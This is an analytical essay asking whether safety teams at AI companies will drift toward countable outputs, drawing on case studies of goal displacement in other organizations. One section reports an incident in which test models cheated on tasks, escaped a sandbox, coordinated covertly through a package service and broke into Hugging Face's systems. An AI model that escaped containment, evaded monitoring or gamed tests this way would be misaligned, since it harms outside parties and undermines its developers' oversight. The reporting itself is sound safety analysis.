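# What goal-displacement findings predict for safety teams inside frontier AI companies

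## Safety teams, their mission and the meaning of goal displacement

A safety team is a group inside an AI company whose stated task is to prevent severe harm from the company's models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or act against its developers without their being able to stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, all have safety teams.

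In the sociology of organizations, goal displacement is the process by which an organization comes to pursue a means or a measure instead of its stated purpose. Sociologists have often found it in organizations whose goals are hard to measure. A safety team's goal seems to be hard to measure too, since catastrophes that never happen can't be counted. This suggests that some safety teams will come to pursue papers, test scores, filters or sign-offs while believing that they are working to prevent catastrophe. The prediction could well be wrong, since sociologists drew the idea from party officials and government clerks, not from AI safety researchers, many of whom took the job because of the mission.

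### What safety teams do

Companies state their safety teams' missions broadly. *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, an undated OpenAI job notice, gives the Preparedness team the task of "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks" from frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it remains. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team "aims to reduce existential risks from AI systems", meaning risks to humanity's survival or its long-term future, as Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Anthropic divides the work among several teams. Its *Research* page says that the Alignment team studies the risks of AI models and looks for ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless", while the Frontier Red Team examines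 what the models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* gives the Frontier Red Team's goal as "to make the entire world safer".

No one can carry out a safety team's mission in a single morning. In a normal year, people on these teams run experiments, test new models before release, build defenses and write reports. Each activity produces something an outsider can count, and four of these outputs could take the mission's place.

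The most familiar example is the published paper. "Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control", published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, studies how to confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both good and harmful uses) to particular modules of a language model, so that the developer can switch those modules off. Such papers are easy to count. Anthropic's website shows a running total of posts for each research team, and one recent version listed 51 for Alignment and 38 for the Frontier Red Team. These totals are not evidence that anyone gets promoted for raising them.

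Testing yields benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. SLEIGHT-Bench, presented on Anthropic's blog in May 2026, tests monitors, the programs that watch an AI system for misconduct. It consists of records of evasive AI behavior that exploit monitors' blind spots, and a monitor does better the more of these records it catches. Other tests look for dangerous abilities in the model itself. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, the staff who design these tests must build sensors for emerging risks before anyone has a real-world example to calibrate them against.

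A mitigation is a measure that a company adds to a model or product to reduce harm, and it counts as shipped once it runs in the product. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with things like chemical weapons. After releasing them, Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to work on related problems, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around such defenses.

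OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are safety frameworks, published rules on which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Before a launch, staff check the model and its safeguards against the framework, and the company then publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, OpenAI assigns the Preparedness team the job of "setting mitigation targets" by maintaining the framework, and also of working with other staff to reach those targets. A new model passes review when its safeguards meet them. There are decent reasons for having the same team set the targets and help meet them, since few others would know where to set them, but it means a pass is partly the team's own work.

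### From Michels to Perrow

Discussions of goal displacement usually start with Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who studied the Social Democratic Party of Germany before the First World War. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits him with noticing it first, and adds that the new goals often serve the interests of employees. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, begins by arguing that people without power can press their claims only if they organize. But an organization needs full-time leaders, and they come to dominate the members who elected them. The members built the party to achieve socialism and democracy, but its leaders come to want to preserve it for its own sake. Michels thought this so regular that he called it an iron law. Later critics disagree. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*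 (2024) credits him with sharp insights into bureaucracy but rejects the law. This dispute matters less for safety teams than it might seem, because the prediction about them requires only that organizations tend to behave this way, not that they always do.

The classic account of this process is a 1940 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Merton argues, roughly, that a bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it instills in them more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer overbuilds a bridge. The devotion then shifts from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The problem becomes visible only when a case arises that the rules were not designed for and the official applies them anyway.

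Merton illustrates goal displacement with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization authorities denied him his papers because they held that Byrd's Antarctic expedition had taken him out of the country, though he had sailed on a ship under the American flag. The residence rule presumably existed to pick out people with a real attachment to the country, but the officials no longer considered that purpose when they applied it.

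Merton's officials hold their posts for life, rise by seniority and hardly compete with one another, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company can change employers at short notice. If displacement depended on pensions and seniority, Merton's essay would not apply to such a researcher. But he also makes a more general claim, which doesn't depend on the kind of career, that officials adapt their thoughts and feelings to the career in front of them. His officials also cling to rules, while the worry about safety teams is mostly about counts. The evidence that counts can displace goals too comes from field studies of other organizations.

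To tell whether an organization's goal has been displaced, one needs a way to identify its goals. In 1961, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered one by distinguishing official goals from operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes an organization puts forward in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Perrow called them "purposely vague and general" (as quoted on Quotewise) and noted that they leave out the many decisions among different ways of reaching a goal and the order of priority when there are several goals. Operative goals are the ends an organization seeks through its actual operating policies. Perrow argued that one has to look at operative goals to understand how organizations behave.

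"Reduce existential risks" is an official goal in this sense. A manager cannot tell from it whether the next hire should study the inner workings of models or improve a filter, or whether to delay a launch for a test that might find nothing. A safety team's operative goal is the purpose shown by such choices, including where effort and money go and whom the company promotes. Perrow later applied the distinction to a general hospital. Its official statements changed only gradually, while its policies shifted from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile.

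An organization's official and operative goals can differ without anything having gone wrong. The course notes in UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2* say that official goals give an organization legitimacy, while operative goals give employees direction and criteria for judging their performance. *Organizational goals*, a research review by Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018), also treats it as established that official goals do not always reflect what drives behavior. It repeats a warning from the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March that only individuals have goals, not groups. A team's "operative goal" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in many people's choices, and it need not match what any of them is thinking.

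Goal displacement doesn't require bad faith. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. One will give a publishable result by spring, and the other might reveal a serious flaw in how the company tests its models, or might reveal nothing. The researcher picks the first for respectable reasons, and so do most colleagues, year after year. Everyone on the team still sincerely cares about preventing catastrophe. Merton thought that members of a group seldom fully notice when this has happened to them, and that pride in their craft perhaps explains more of it than self-interest does.

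Goal displacement is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law and with deliberate cheating. Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target, which can happen while everyone still pursues the original purpose. Deliberate cheating means knowingly reporting a misleading result, whereas a team whose goal has been displaced can report every result honestly.

Any goal is also a means to some further goal, so an observer can find "displacement" almost anywhere by choosing where in the chain to look. No definition quite removes this difficulty. Google DeepMind's safety staff want to reduce existential risk. One level down, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* states the goal of the mitigation work as "to de-risk model launches". That may be displacement, or just a sensible division of labor in which one group handles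 launches because some of the risk comes from them. The wording doesn't show which, but a case in which a safer launch and a safer world call for different choices could settle it, for instance because the safest choice is not to launch.

### The prediction as an argument

The prediction has four premises. The first uses the term "intangible goal", meaning a goal whose achievement nobody can observe directly or soon.

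1. The mission of a safety team is an intangible goal.
2. Organizations with intangible goals tend to drift toward what they can count.
3. AI companies reward the countable outputs of safety work.
4. Those outputs can rise while risk does not fall.

Therefore, one or more of the countable outputs is likely to become the operative goal of safety teams.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty, since premise 2 states only a tendency and safety teams might be exceptions. The argument depends mostly on that premise. Premise 1 brings safety teams within the scope of the tendency, and premise 3 adds a pressure in the same direction. Premise 4 makes the conclusion worth worrying about, because if a team could raise its paper count only by lowering the risk of catastrophe, a team that chased papers would still be doing its job.

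An early indicator of catastrophe would make premise 1 false. It would have to be a quantity that a company can measure within a year or so, that tracks the real level of risk, and that a team can improve only by reducing that risk. A partial indicator seems more likely than a complete one. Perhaps companies can measure protection against some known kinds of misuse fairly well but can hardly measure protection against a model's own misbehavior. The argument would then apply to some safety teams and not to others.

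Premise 2 is vulnerable to selection bias. Sociologists tend to write case studies about organizations in which something interesting happened, and are less likely to study one that quietly keeps to its purpose for forty years. The cases therefore show that drift occurs, but not how often. Overturning the premise would take a sample of organizations with intangible goals, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, most of which stayed on course. Evidence that drift happens mainly under conditions that safety teams lack, such as the lifelong posts of Merton's officials, would also weaken it.

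A record of promotions, pay and hiring in which countable output made little difference would count against premise 3. Someone who spent a year on a finding too dangerous to publish, or who persuaded the company to hold back a model, would advance as fast as a colleague with five papers. At least some managers are aware of the issue. OpenAI's notice for the data scientist post asks for experience with metrics and monitoring that change outcomes, "not just reporting". That is encouraging, but it is easy to ask for this in a job notice, and the notice doesn't show how the company decides promotions.

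Premise 4 says only that outputs *can* rise without a fall in risk, so one clear example is enough to establish it. The stronger claim, which is the one that matters, is that this happens often enough to mislead the people who rely on the outputs. For benchmark scores, a held-out audit could refute the stronger claim. In such an audit, people who didn't train the model use a test kept from its trainers to check whether a better score reflects better behavior. If audit results improved in step with scores across many models, there would be little reason to worry about benchmark scores. Papers, mitigations and reviews would each need a separate check.

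Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is too easy to confirm. It names four candidates and requires only one, and any busy safety team will have a long list of papers or launches, which shows nothing by itself. Cases where the output conflicts with the mission are more informative. Suppose a team learns, a week before a launch, that its main test understates a danger, and repairing the test would lower the score and delay the model. If the team leaves the test alone, and does so again the next time, the score has probably become its operative goal. But perhaps the team asked for the delay and the executives refused. It is then an overruled team, one that still pursues its mission but lacks the power or resources to act on it. The reorganizations at OpenAI raise the question of which description fits. The two cases look the same from outside, because the model ships with a bad test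 either way, but changing what the company rewards would help only in the first.

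## Why the prevention of catastrophe is hard to measure

A safety team's success is hard to measure because it consists of catastrophes that don't happen. A fire brigade can count the fires it puts out, but a team whose filter keeps someone from building a biological weapon may never learn that this person existed. The outcome would have been the same if the team had done nothing and nobody had tried to build one. This is the main reason to think the team's mission is an intangible goal, the kind that the sociologists Warner and Havens tied to goal displacement in 1968.

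Catastrophes are also rare, so there is very little to count, and nobody can see what would have happened without the safety team. If a company goes five years without a disaster, its safety team may deserve the credit, or the models may have been too weak to do much harm, or the people who wanted to misuse them may have been incompetent. Police departments have a milder version of this problem. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (1993), on how to judge agencies with vague goals, the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that a rise in robberies isn't necessarily the fault of the police, and that they shouldn't automatically get credit for a fall. But the police can at least count robberies. Medical researchers estimate what would have happened without a treatment by giving some patients a placebo. No AI company is going to run a similar experiment by releasing half its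 models without a safety team, and it would have too few releases to learn much if it did.

### What a clean record is worth

If a company makes *n* independent releases, each with the same unknown probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The result is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is a 95% upper bound on the risk per release. After 20 clean releases the bound is about 15%, which is too high to be reassuring, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean releases.

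A clean record tells a manager little about whether the safety team is any good. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% per release with a useless team and 0.5% with a good one, the probability that twenty releases pass cleanly is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, with the useless team and 0.995²⁰, or 0.90, with the good one. The clean record is only 1.1 times as likely with the good team. A manager who initially saw a 50% chance that the team was good should now raise that to about 52.5%.

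Waiting longer doesn't help much. A clean record would have to run to about 460 releases before it was ten times as likely with the good team as with the useless one, and even the good team has only a one in ten chance of getting that far without a catastrophe. A catastrophe wouldn't settle the question either. The probability of at least one in 20 releases is 0.18 with the useless team and 0.10 with the good one. That is less than a twofold difference, so a company that fired its safety team after a catastrophe would often be firing a good one.

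These risks are made up, since nobody knows the real ones. If the real ones are lower, a clean record is even weaker evidence that a team is good. With risks of 0.1% and 0.05%, twenty clean releases are only 1.01 times as likely under the good team as under the other.

Real releases are neither independent nor alike, which makes a clean record even less informative. A company's successive models share training methods, safeguards and staff, so a flaw that doesn't cause a catastrophe in one release probably won't cause one in the next few. In the extreme case where all 20 releases must have the same outcome, they carry as much information as one release, and the upper bound on the risk is 95%. The models also become more capable. If earlier models couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever the safety team did, their clean record is no evidence about the team and little evidence about the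 first model that could. Pooling several companies' records would give more releases, but the result would describe the industry rather than any particular team.

### Safety teams in Wilson's typology

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's daily work ("outputs") and whether they can observe its results ("outcomes"). He expected each type to behave differently.

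| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example | What Wilson expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays pensions | Managers can hold staff to targets, but the easily measured parts of the job may crowd out the rest |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Managers supervise how staff do the work, and standard procedures multiply |
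| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Managers judge results and rely on professional pride and a sense of mission for the rest |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrol, schoolteaching | Managers seize on whatever they can measure and step in after complaints or crises, which staff resent |

A safety team looks mostly procedural. Its managers can see that staff ran the tests, wrote the system card and installed the filter, but not whether the world is safer as a result. Wilson would expect such a team to worry more about whether it ran the tests properly than whether the tests do any good. Safety research is closer to coping, because a manager who reads a finished paper can't easily tell whether its author dropped a more important question to write it. Filters against well-understood kinds of misuse are closer to production.

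Ordinary agencies have mixtures like this too. Tavich (2017), in *Social sector productivity*, applied the typology to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development and classed policy advice as a procedural task and child protection as a coping task. Paying pensions was a production task, except that it included fraud prevention, which takes more judgment and is harder to observe. Wilson himself advised using the typology "with caution". Scholars have relied on it heavily, although, according to *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, nobody had systematically measured its two dimensions at any level of government. The typology is better treated as a set of guesses about where to look than as evidence that safety teams will drift.

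Market competition does little to show whether a company's safety team is succeeding. Wilson noted that schools and hospitals in a competitive market needn't define success, because the market does it for them when they survive or fail. But an AI company's customers pay for the model, and they can't tell any better than its managers whether a year passed without catastrophe because the company was safe or because it was lucky.

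### Measuring things short of catastrophe

All the arithmetic above concerns catastrophes, but a safety team can count other things. Wilson thought the search for city-wide measures of police success was doomed, since the usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, may have no relation to public order. He proposed instead that the police pick a neighborhood with a particular problem, such as frequent brawls at a bar or muggings in a park, and measure conditions there before and after they act. They could hire a resident to count suspected drug dealers at set hours, or survey the neighbors by telephone. He thought these small measures were among the few valid ones.

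For safety teams, the counterpart would be what Tavich calls an intermediate outcome, a shorter-term and more visible goal on the way to the final one. Benchmark scores are the obvious candidate, but they have their own problems as substitutes for outcomes. Resistance to expert attack seems more promising. A company can pay skilled people to try to get weapons instructions past its filter, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. The rule of three is useful here because attacks are easy to repeat. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% per attempt.

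That bound applies only to attempts like the ones the experts made. A real attacker can keep trying until something works, and may think of a method that nobody working for the company considered. Still, if experts can break a filter in an afternoon, the filter is bad, and the company can find this out before anyone gets hurt. Expert testing works less well for a model's own misbehavior, because the model may act differently when it recognizes a test.

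Teams can also count incidents and near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but didn't. Aviation, health care and industry already do this, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and their reporting systems let investigators study single cases and look for patterns across many. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so counting them partly solves the problem of small numbers. Similar work has begun for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception, and 25 of the cases involve both. The catalogue helps show what agents do, but it can't yield a rate because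 nobody knows how many incidents went undocumented.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which was the more active of the two. They tried to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

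OpenAI had received warnings for about two months. Its later *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes them. On May 8, an agent in training that needed the internet to complete its task tried and failed to reach it through Artifactory, the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. On May 12, another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file, and more notes followed until the service had become a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity.

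On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage on July 4, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but the agents had regained internet access by July 8.

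Between July 11 and July 13, they used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had detected the intrusion and knew that an autonomous AI system was behind it, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI made the connection on July 20. An alert about separate activity inside its own network had led its staff to some Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the intrusion.

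Much of this supports the case for measurement. Safety teams exist partly to prevent AI systems from escaping their developers' control, and this incident, though not a catastrophe, produced events that could be counted. Anyone tracking how often agents got out of the sandbox, or how long staff took to stop them, would have seen a problem by the end of May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

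A company can't observe what would have happened without its safety team, but it can sometimes repeat a test without one safeguard. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and ran it with and without the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. In preliminary experiments, these could cut the tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

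The incident also shows that a team can miss a worsening problem if it tracks only a total. When OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

If a company judged its safety team by the number of incidents on file, the team could also improve its record by testing and monitoring less. The break-in happened during a test that OpenAI ran partly to find out which safeguards its models needed. A company that never tested for hacking ability would have had no such incident to report, and a company with poor monitoring might have had one without knowing. OpenAI itself didn't know for at least a week that its models were responsible.

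### Learning from a single event

Organizations faced this difficulty long before AI. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two broad strategies organizations use to learn when history gives them few events. They can experience an event more richly, by studying more of its details and from more points of view, or they can simulate experience, by examining near misses or working out what might have happened under other conditions. OpenAI did both after the break-in. It reconstructed the agents' actions, in places minute by minute, and reran its test with different safeguards.

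March and colleagues didn't think these methods guarantee valid knowledge. An organization needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and these needs can conflict. In their example, two aircraft nearly collide, and the fact that the pilots avoided each other can be taken as a sign of how close they came to disaster or as a sign that the system works. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, likewise argue that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. The June 27 alert fits their argument, since responders saw much of what was going on and the tests continued. It is only one case, though, and alerts that lead nowhere are common in any large computer network.

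OpenAI's own explanation has the same ambiguity. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that may have been impossible. There is good evidence for this, since 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. But OpenAI also describes cheating on tests as a problem in all current frontier models, and found that it increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Both explanations can be true, but the first suggests repairing the test and the sandbox, while the second suggests changing how models are trained. OpenAI plans to do both. One incident can't show which explanation matters more, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. That is a good reason to have outsiders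 investigate, as METR has urged, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Which parts of the mission are intangible

For known kinds of misuse, resistance to expert attack is fairly close to the early indicator that would defeat the first premise, provided the company doesn't choose weak attackers. Containment is measurable too. A company can find out within weeks whether its agents get out of a sandbox and how quickly staff shut them down, and it can plant test breaches to check that its monitoring works. Raw counts of incidents and near misses are worse measures because they fall when people stop looking, so they are more useful as material for investigation than as a score.

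The overall probability of catastrophe remains intangible, as do a particular team's share of any reduction in it and most of the work on misbehavior by future models. A team can measure how today's models behave in today's tests, but it can't yet observe whether its methods will work on a model that is more capable than any it has studied, or on one that behaves well only when it detects signs of monitoring. Risks from such models are a large part of what Google DeepMind's team means by existential risk.

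The first premise therefore holds for the mission as a whole but not for some of the work done under it. If intangible goals cause drift, people who build filters against known misuse should drift less than people who study how future models might act against their developers. Because the mission includes both kinds of work, a safety team can also drift easily without leaving it. The team can keep moving staff from studying future models to building filters, where they will make real, visible progress, while the risks that nobody can measure get less and less attention.

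## What studies of other organizations found

The paper best known for linking intangible goals to goal displacement is Warner and Havens's *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (1968). They argued that people who can't tell whether their work serves the stated goal will turn to things they can see, such as the size of the membership, the budget and the upkeep of the organization itself. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is mostly theory. Warner and Havens reasoned from concepts and other sociologists' case studies, and didn't compare a sample of organizations with tangible goals against a sample with intangible ones. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether organizations with intangible goals tend to drift, or estimate how often the mechanism operates.

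### An employment agency, adult schools and workshops for the blind

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau described a public employment agency whose interviewers matched unemployed people with vacancies. At first the managers counted only interviews, so interviewers hurried through as many as they could and spent little time finding anyone a job. The managers then began tracking more statistics, including referrals to employers and placements (referrals that led to a job). Interviewers worked harder at placing people, but they also hid vacancy notices from one another so that they could make the placements themselves. When a client was about to return to his old employer after a temporary layoff, an interviewer might write up the old job as a vacancy, refer the client to it and record a placement.

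Blau also compared two sections of the agency. In the more competitive one, interviewers who hoarded vacancies did better than their colleagues, but the section as a whole filled a smaller share of its vacancies than the cooperative one. The cooperative section's supervisor gave the statistics less weight when rating staff, and its members shared a professional view of how to serve clients. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two sections. The agency's goal was also tangible, since anyone can see whether a client has found work. Blau's study is therefore evidence that counts can distort work even when the goal is easy to observe, which is a slightly different claim from the second premise.

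Burton Clark's *Adult Education in Transition* (1956) examined the adult schools of Los Angeles, whose purpose was vague enough to cover almost any course. Adults didn't have to attend, the school system treated adult education as marginal, and state funding depended on attendance. Administrators therefore opened classes that people would sign up for and closed those that people stopped attending, whatever an educator might have thought of them. This arrangement, which Clark called an enrollment economy, could develop without anyone lying.

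The administrators came to describe their work roughly as teaching adults what they want to learn. If they were right that adult schools exist for this, the schools' purpose changed for good reasons. Still, the schools resembled safety teams in an important way, because they were small units with vague purposes inside larger organizations whose main business was something else.

Robert Scott's *The Factory as a Social Service Organization* (1967) is about workshops for the blind, whose official purpose was to help blind people work and, where possible, move on to ordinary jobs. The workshops supported themselves partly by selling goods such as brooms and mops. Managers needed fast workers to fill orders, and the fastest were usually the most ready for ordinary jobs. So the workshops came to keep the people they should have been helping to move on, and had little reason to take on those who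 most needed training. Ordinary employers were also reluctant to hire blind workers, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the workshops' own incentives.

### Exam results in Texas

A sociologist who spends months in a few offices can see how goal displacement works but not how common it is, whereas researchers who study Texas schools have records from the whole state. In the 1990s, Texas rated schools by the share of students who passed standardized exams, and schools could exempt some students, for instance by classing them as needing special education. In *Goal Displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) treated liberal use of these exemptions as a form of organizational cheating and found more of it where resources were scarce and task demands extreme.

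This suggests that people manipulate a count when they can't do the job it's supposed to measure. However, a district with extreme demands probably also has more students who qualify for an exemption, so some of the exemptions that look like cheating may be legitimate.

Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, asked whether the pressure on Texas schools was good for students in the long run. A high school that the state rated Low Performing risked layoffs or closure. To avoid that rating, a school needed at least 25% of its students to pass each tenth-grade exam in 1995, and the required pass rate rose by five percentage points a year, to 50% in 2000. Because of this increase, the same school could be at risk of the rating with some year groups and safe with others, so Deming and colleagues could compare them.

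Students in the year groups at risk of the lowest rating scored higher in math, were more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned about 1% more at age 25. But in schools close to a higher rating, called Recognized, the pressure didn't raise scores, and the weakest students later got less education and earned less. Deming and colleagues think the schools probably harmed these students by classing them as eligible for special education to keep them out of the pass rate.

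The same count therefore did both good and harm. Apparently, schools near the bottom had to teach their weak students more math, while schools near the higher rating could raise their pass rates by exempting weak students. For a safety team, too, much depends on whether the easiest way to improve a number also reduces risk.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English National Health Service is probably the best-documented case, and scholars disagree about it. In 2001, the government began publishing a star rating for each trust (a public body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances), based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers who did badly could lose their jobs.

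Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report large gains in English emergency care. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The target became central to their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The other UK countries had the same target but didn't tie it to star ratings (Bevan and Hamblin 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). The target seems to have had little effect in England until people's reputations depended on it.

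Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Spot checks of waiting lists at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The eye hospital is the clearest example of displacement, because the harm to patients did not depend on any false reporting.

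These episodes don't show the targets' average effect, which *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated by comparing England with Scotland. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 and didn't adopt the targets. England capped waits for planned treatment at 18 months in 2001 and lowered the cap in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted about 11% more patients for planned treatment.

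Emergency admissions didn't fall and deaths didn't rise, either of which might have happened if the hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other patients. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, although the targets may not have been the cause.

Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation. They calculated what share of each hospital's waiting list would breach the target unless the hospital treated those patients within the quarter. When that share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, but it also removed about 14 more from its list and suspended about eight more, which kept them out of the count. Propper and colleagues thought this probably did little harm. But they conceded that their death rates covered only treated patients, so the rates would miss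 harm to anyone who came off the list without treatment.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for the distortions that critics had predicted from the four-hour target for emergency department waits. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the distortions.

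Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the same target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and distorted some medical decisions, but that mortality fell by 14%. According to the IFS, a British research institute, mortality fell most among patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where speed matters, and there was no effect for a number of cancers. One would expect this pattern if shorter waits were saving lives.

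Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of evidence each side used. Bevan and Hood relied on inspections and inquiries, which pick up individual scandals, while Kelman and Friedman used statistics on every trust, which can miss a rare practice even if it is deadly. Bevan and Hood also compared official figures with patient surveys. In 2004–05, the official figures had 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. That gap could suggest gaming on a huge scale, but it was about as large two years earlier, when most trusts had an official figure of about 90% and 69% of patients surveyed reported a stay of under four hours. The patients' own reports had improved by eight points, so much of the official gain over those two years was probably real.

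The English evidence counts against a simple version of the second premise. People can pursue a target hard without losing sight of the purpose, at least when the target is part of the purpose, as shorter waits are for patients who want treatment sooner. Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting-time targets may have served as a mission for staff, because most people agreed that long waits were a problem. Hospitals also got extra money, which presumably made it easier to cut waits without neglecting anything else.

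This offers only limited reassurance about safety teams. Hospitals record deaths, so researchers could check whether the targets hurt patients, and a manager whose shortcuts harmed patients might see deaths rise and have a reason to stop. A safety team that neglected future models to ship filters might get no such warning.

### Banks that report too much

Banks' duty to report suspicious transactions is closer to a safety team's mission, because it is meant to help the authorities stop crimes that are hard to observe. An American bank must file a report when it suspects money laundering, and investigators use these reports to choose their targets. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, pointed out that the government fines banks for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. If the fines are high enough, a sensible bank will report nearly everything, which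 makes its reports useless to investigators.

In Takáts's model, the bank sees a high or low signal about each transaction. Suppose that 1% of transactions are money laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time (both figures are invented). About 8% of the transactions with a high signal are then laundering, compared with about 0.1% of those with a low signal. If the bank reports only the transactions with a high signal, investigators know that each one has about an 8% chance of being laundering. If it reports every transaction, they know only that each has a 1% chance.

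The bank will report even low-signal transactions once the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing. This happens when the fine exceeds *c*/(*β*₀*I*₀), where *c* is the cost of a report, *β*₀ is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, and *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the threshold in this example is about $890,000. In the model, when laundering becomes more harmful, the government should investigate more but lower the fines, because extra investigation already makes silence riskier for the bank.

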